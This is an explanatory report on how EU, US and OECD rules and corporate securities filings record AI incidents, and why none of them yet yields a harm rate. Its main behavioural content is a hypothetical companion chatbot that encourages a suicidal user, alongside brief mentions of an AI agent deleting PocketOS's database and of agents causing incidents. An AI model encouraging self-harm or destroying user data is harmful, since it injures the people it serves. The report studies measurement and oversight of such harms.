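The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in a listed area such as hiring, education or policing. The main reporting duty, in *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened.

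An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The training company AI CERTs gives the example of biased credit scoring that systematically excludes some groups.

Article 73 gives the provider at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone died and 2 if critical infrastructure was disrupted. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article doesn't require anyone to report how often people used the system, find out how the injured person fared later, or publish the report.

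The duty to report also applies only when the provider sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. If a rejected job applicant never complains, the provider may have nothing to report. The probability that such harms are recorded could stay low even if every company obeyed the law.

For AI medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because separate medical device rules already cover injuries. A researcher counting Article 73 reports would therefore miss most patients harmed by those devices.

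### Did the July 2026 amendment postpone the duty?

The European Union's rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules to these dates. Commentary from before July 2026 gives the original starting date of August 2026. Santoro assumed that date in April, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the official guidance to apply from then.

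The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) therefore lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the later dates for incident reporting as well.

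The central bank's reading is more convincing. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, including all those now on sale, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So although Article 73 is formally in force, it is hard to see which company has to report under it yet.

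The exemption could distort the figures for years. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling copies of it without reporting incidents, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. At first, reports will come mainly from new or redesigned systems. The number of reports will rise as these systems replace older ones, even if the harm rate doesn't change.

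### What providers must monitor

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. No other part of the Act is as likely to produce usage figures, but providers don't have to publish them. The European Union has also dropped a plan to impose a common monitoring template, and the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This gives companies flexibility, but one provider of hiring software may count applicants while another counts automated scores, so their harm rates would not be comparable.

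The Act does not usually class chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk systems. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models behind them, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the amendment leaves it in place. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply, including by monitoring their models after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the code nor Article 72 sets out a method for analysing the data.

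They also criticise the Act for sending reports to different authorities without requiring anyone to combine or publish them. The amendment partly addresses this. Many companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will report directly to the AI Office, and national authorities must tell the Commission about the incidents they receive. The Commission could therefore combine all the reports, but it still doesn't have to publish them.

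### American laws and the OECD's framework

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. California sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm that affects one user at a time would not meet that threshold, however many users were affected in total.

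From July 2027, SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office must post the data online. The figure counts referrals, so one person who receives ten adds ten to the total.

The OECD's common reporting framework is a standard set of headings for describing an incident. It does not require anyone to report incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the EU is seeking to align its approach with the framework. This could make incident counts, the numerator in a rate of harm, easier to compare across countries.

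| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Must they state usage? | Must they follow up the people affected? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | A serious incident | No | No, only investigate the incident | No required publication |
| EU Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems keep their own monitoring records | Continuous | No common measure | Not specifically | No required publication |
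| EU Article 55 and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | A serious incident | No | Not specifically | No required publication of incidents |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | A catastrophic harm, or certain security and control failures | No | No | Individual reports stay confidential; lawmakers get an anonymised summary |
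| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Similar to SB 53 | No | No | No required publication of individual reports |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year | Only the number of referrals | No | The referral data |
| OECD framework | Nobody has to | A government or organisation chooses to use it | No duty | No duty | Depends on who uses it |

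Of these laws, only SB 243 will lead to regular publication of a figure for each company, a count of what chatbots did in response to possible danger. The European reports will describe actual harms but may not be available to outsiders. Santoro finds a similar gap in US health regulation, where federal rules require companies and hospitals to describe training data and how they manage bias, but not to report rates of adverse outcomes.

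### One injury under each regime

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot about suicide for several weeks. The chatbot refers him to a crisis line once but later encourages him. He survives an attempt with permanent injuries, and his family's lawyer informs the company, which also developed the underlying model. This case can be used to compare the regimes, assuming every law is fully in effect and the model is large enough to fall under Article 55.

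| Regime | What goes on record | What a harm rate would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 72 and 73 | Probably nothing, because a companion chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system | The harm itself, and usage |
| Article 55 | One confidential report, if the company thinks its model may have contributed | Usage, and the probability that such a harm is reported |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing, because one injury of this kind is far below their thresholds | The harm itself, and usage |
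| SB 243 | One referral in a yearly total | Number of users, and what happened after each referral |
| OECD framework | A standard description, if someone chooses to file one | Usage, and the recording probability |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot has 10 million users in a year and makes 50,000 referrals. Thirty users are injured in similar circumstances, but the company learns of only three. The harm rate is three per million users. Californians would see the 50,000 referrals and the AI Office would have three reports, but neither number gives the rate.

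If the company also had to state its number of users, the AI Office could calculate a rate of 0.3 reported injuries per million users. This would be a tenth of the true harm rate. Dividing three by 50,000 would not give the risk after a referral, because some of the injured users may never have received one. To find that risk, someone would have to follow up a sample of people who received referrals.

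### What companies put in their financial filings

US securities filings offer some evidence of what companies disclose when they decide for themselves which AI risks matter. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading investors. But a serious harm to a member of the public may not be material to a large company.

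*Whose Risks Count?* collected 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that incident's type of risk. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on a sample of 100 incidents (a kappa of 0.92).

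In 950 cases, or half, the company did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. This is effectively the probability that a company reports an incident already in a public database, and the probability is presumably lower for harms that never became public.

The estimate that companies covered half of the incidents is generous, because it counts a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate output as disclosure of a chatbot's false statement. Such a warning does not indicate how often false statements occur. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, which changes what investors learn but would not help anyone calculate a harm rate.

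Disclosure depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. To test whether this was simply because companies disclose few types of risk, the researchers shuffled the types among each company's incidents. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk type in advance for 29% of the harms to society, but they did so for only 1%. The researchers conclude that AI risks enter the filings mainly when they threaten the company's finances.

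Company size may matter too. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, while Tesla had done so before 93% of its own. An injury that would alarm investors in a small company might be immaterial to Amazon. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, even though Alphabet was the only registered company with more incidents than OpenAI.

*Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that disclosure can help. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish specific safety records in their financial filings, whereas AI companies can usually satisfy investors with general warnings. The paper suggests that fines would make more harms financially material, and mentions a proposal to report individual incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events.

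### Proposals for better data

The simplest improvement would be to publish usage figures alongside incident reports. Santoro argues for a defined denominator in healthcare, broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. If electronic health records marked each decision that AI had informed, hospitals could count those decisions. A chatbot company could publish its number of users by age group, which outsiders would need to run the test by Dai and colleagues. Usage figures would supply E, but the recording probability would still be unknown.

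Dividing incidents by usage gives a meaningful rate only if both refer to the same system and version. A report that names only "ChatGPT", for example, can't be matched to the people who used the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving individual instances of AI systems, such as single chat sessions, identifiers linked to information about the system.

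*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments bring together data on integration, usage and impact. Integration data show which products contain a model, usage data show how much people use those products and for what, and impact data record incidents and other effects. After PocketOS's database was deleted, for example, an investigator could have used integration data to trace Anthropic's model through Cursor to PocketOS, whose customers suffered the outage.

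In medicine, Noori and colleagues propose that every use of an AI model should create a record of the model, its output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, likewise hope in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that monitoring can eventually track health outcomes. They expect developers to watch for changes in the model while hospitals check the safety of clinical work, and they warn that holding the data in separate organisations may limit what either can learn. A trusted third party could link these records, following the example of the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Linking the records is the proposal most likely to supply the missing outcomes, but also the hardest to set up.

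Access to a random sample of logs would help outsiders check the accuracy of a company's own count. Moore and colleagues want companies to share harmful and borderline conversations, but these couldn't replace a random sample because they wouldn't show how common harm is.

The AI Office will have some of the necessary powers. Under the amended Act, it will be able to order companies within its remit to explain their systems, give access to them and keep data, and it will be able to appoint independent experts. But the European Union limits the use of information collected this way to the purposes of the Act, so independent researchers can't expect to receive it automatically.

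### Objections

Chat logs and medical records contain some of the most private information people have. Usage totals pose little risk to privacy if the groups are large, but linking someone's conversations to their hospital visits poses a greater risk. The amended Act lets companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but they may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. A system that linked chats to health records would need a different legal basis, probably the user's consent.

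Companies also worry about giving away trade secrets in their usage figures, though California already requires self-driving car companies to report their mileage. Regulators could receive exact figures in confidence and publish rounded ones. For a chatbot with 800 million users, rounding to the nearest 50 million would change the harm rate by at most about 3%. Rounding would give less protection to a firm with a single large customer, and such a firm might reasonably ask for its figures to be combined with those of other firms.

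A harder problem is that a company that searches more thoroughly for harm will find more of it. Suppose two companies have the same amount of use. The first company's agents cause 400 incidents in a year, but it searches only a random tenth of its logs and reports 40. The second company's agents cause 200, and it searches all its logs and reports all 200. The second company appears five times as dangerous, although its agents caused half as many incidents.

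Companies could fix this by reporting how much they searched as well as what they found. If the first company states that it searched a tenth of its logs, anyone can estimate its total at 40 / 0.1, or 400. Regulators could also require every company to search a random sample of its logs using the same definitions, and promise not to penalise a company merely for finding more. Article 73 currently gives companies some reason not to look, because its deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The monitoring duty in Article 72 should weaken this incentive, as long as regulators check how companies carry it out.

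Small deployers, organisations that use AI systems made by others, can fairly object to the cost. A clinic with five doctors can't run a monitoring department, but the software provider could count uses automatically and spare it most of the work. The European Union has already simplified quality-management requirements for small and medium-sized providers.

But deployers often deal directly with the people affected, so exempting them entirely would remove a source of outcome data. They also disclose less in their financial filings. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, and for 24% where they only deployed it.

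Sampling could reduce the burden. If 1,000 clinics each followed up ten randomly chosen patients a year, they would observe 10,000 outcomes. A harm that affected 1% of patients would produce about 100 cases, enough for a useful estimate. Measuring much rarer harms would still require linked records covering millions of people.
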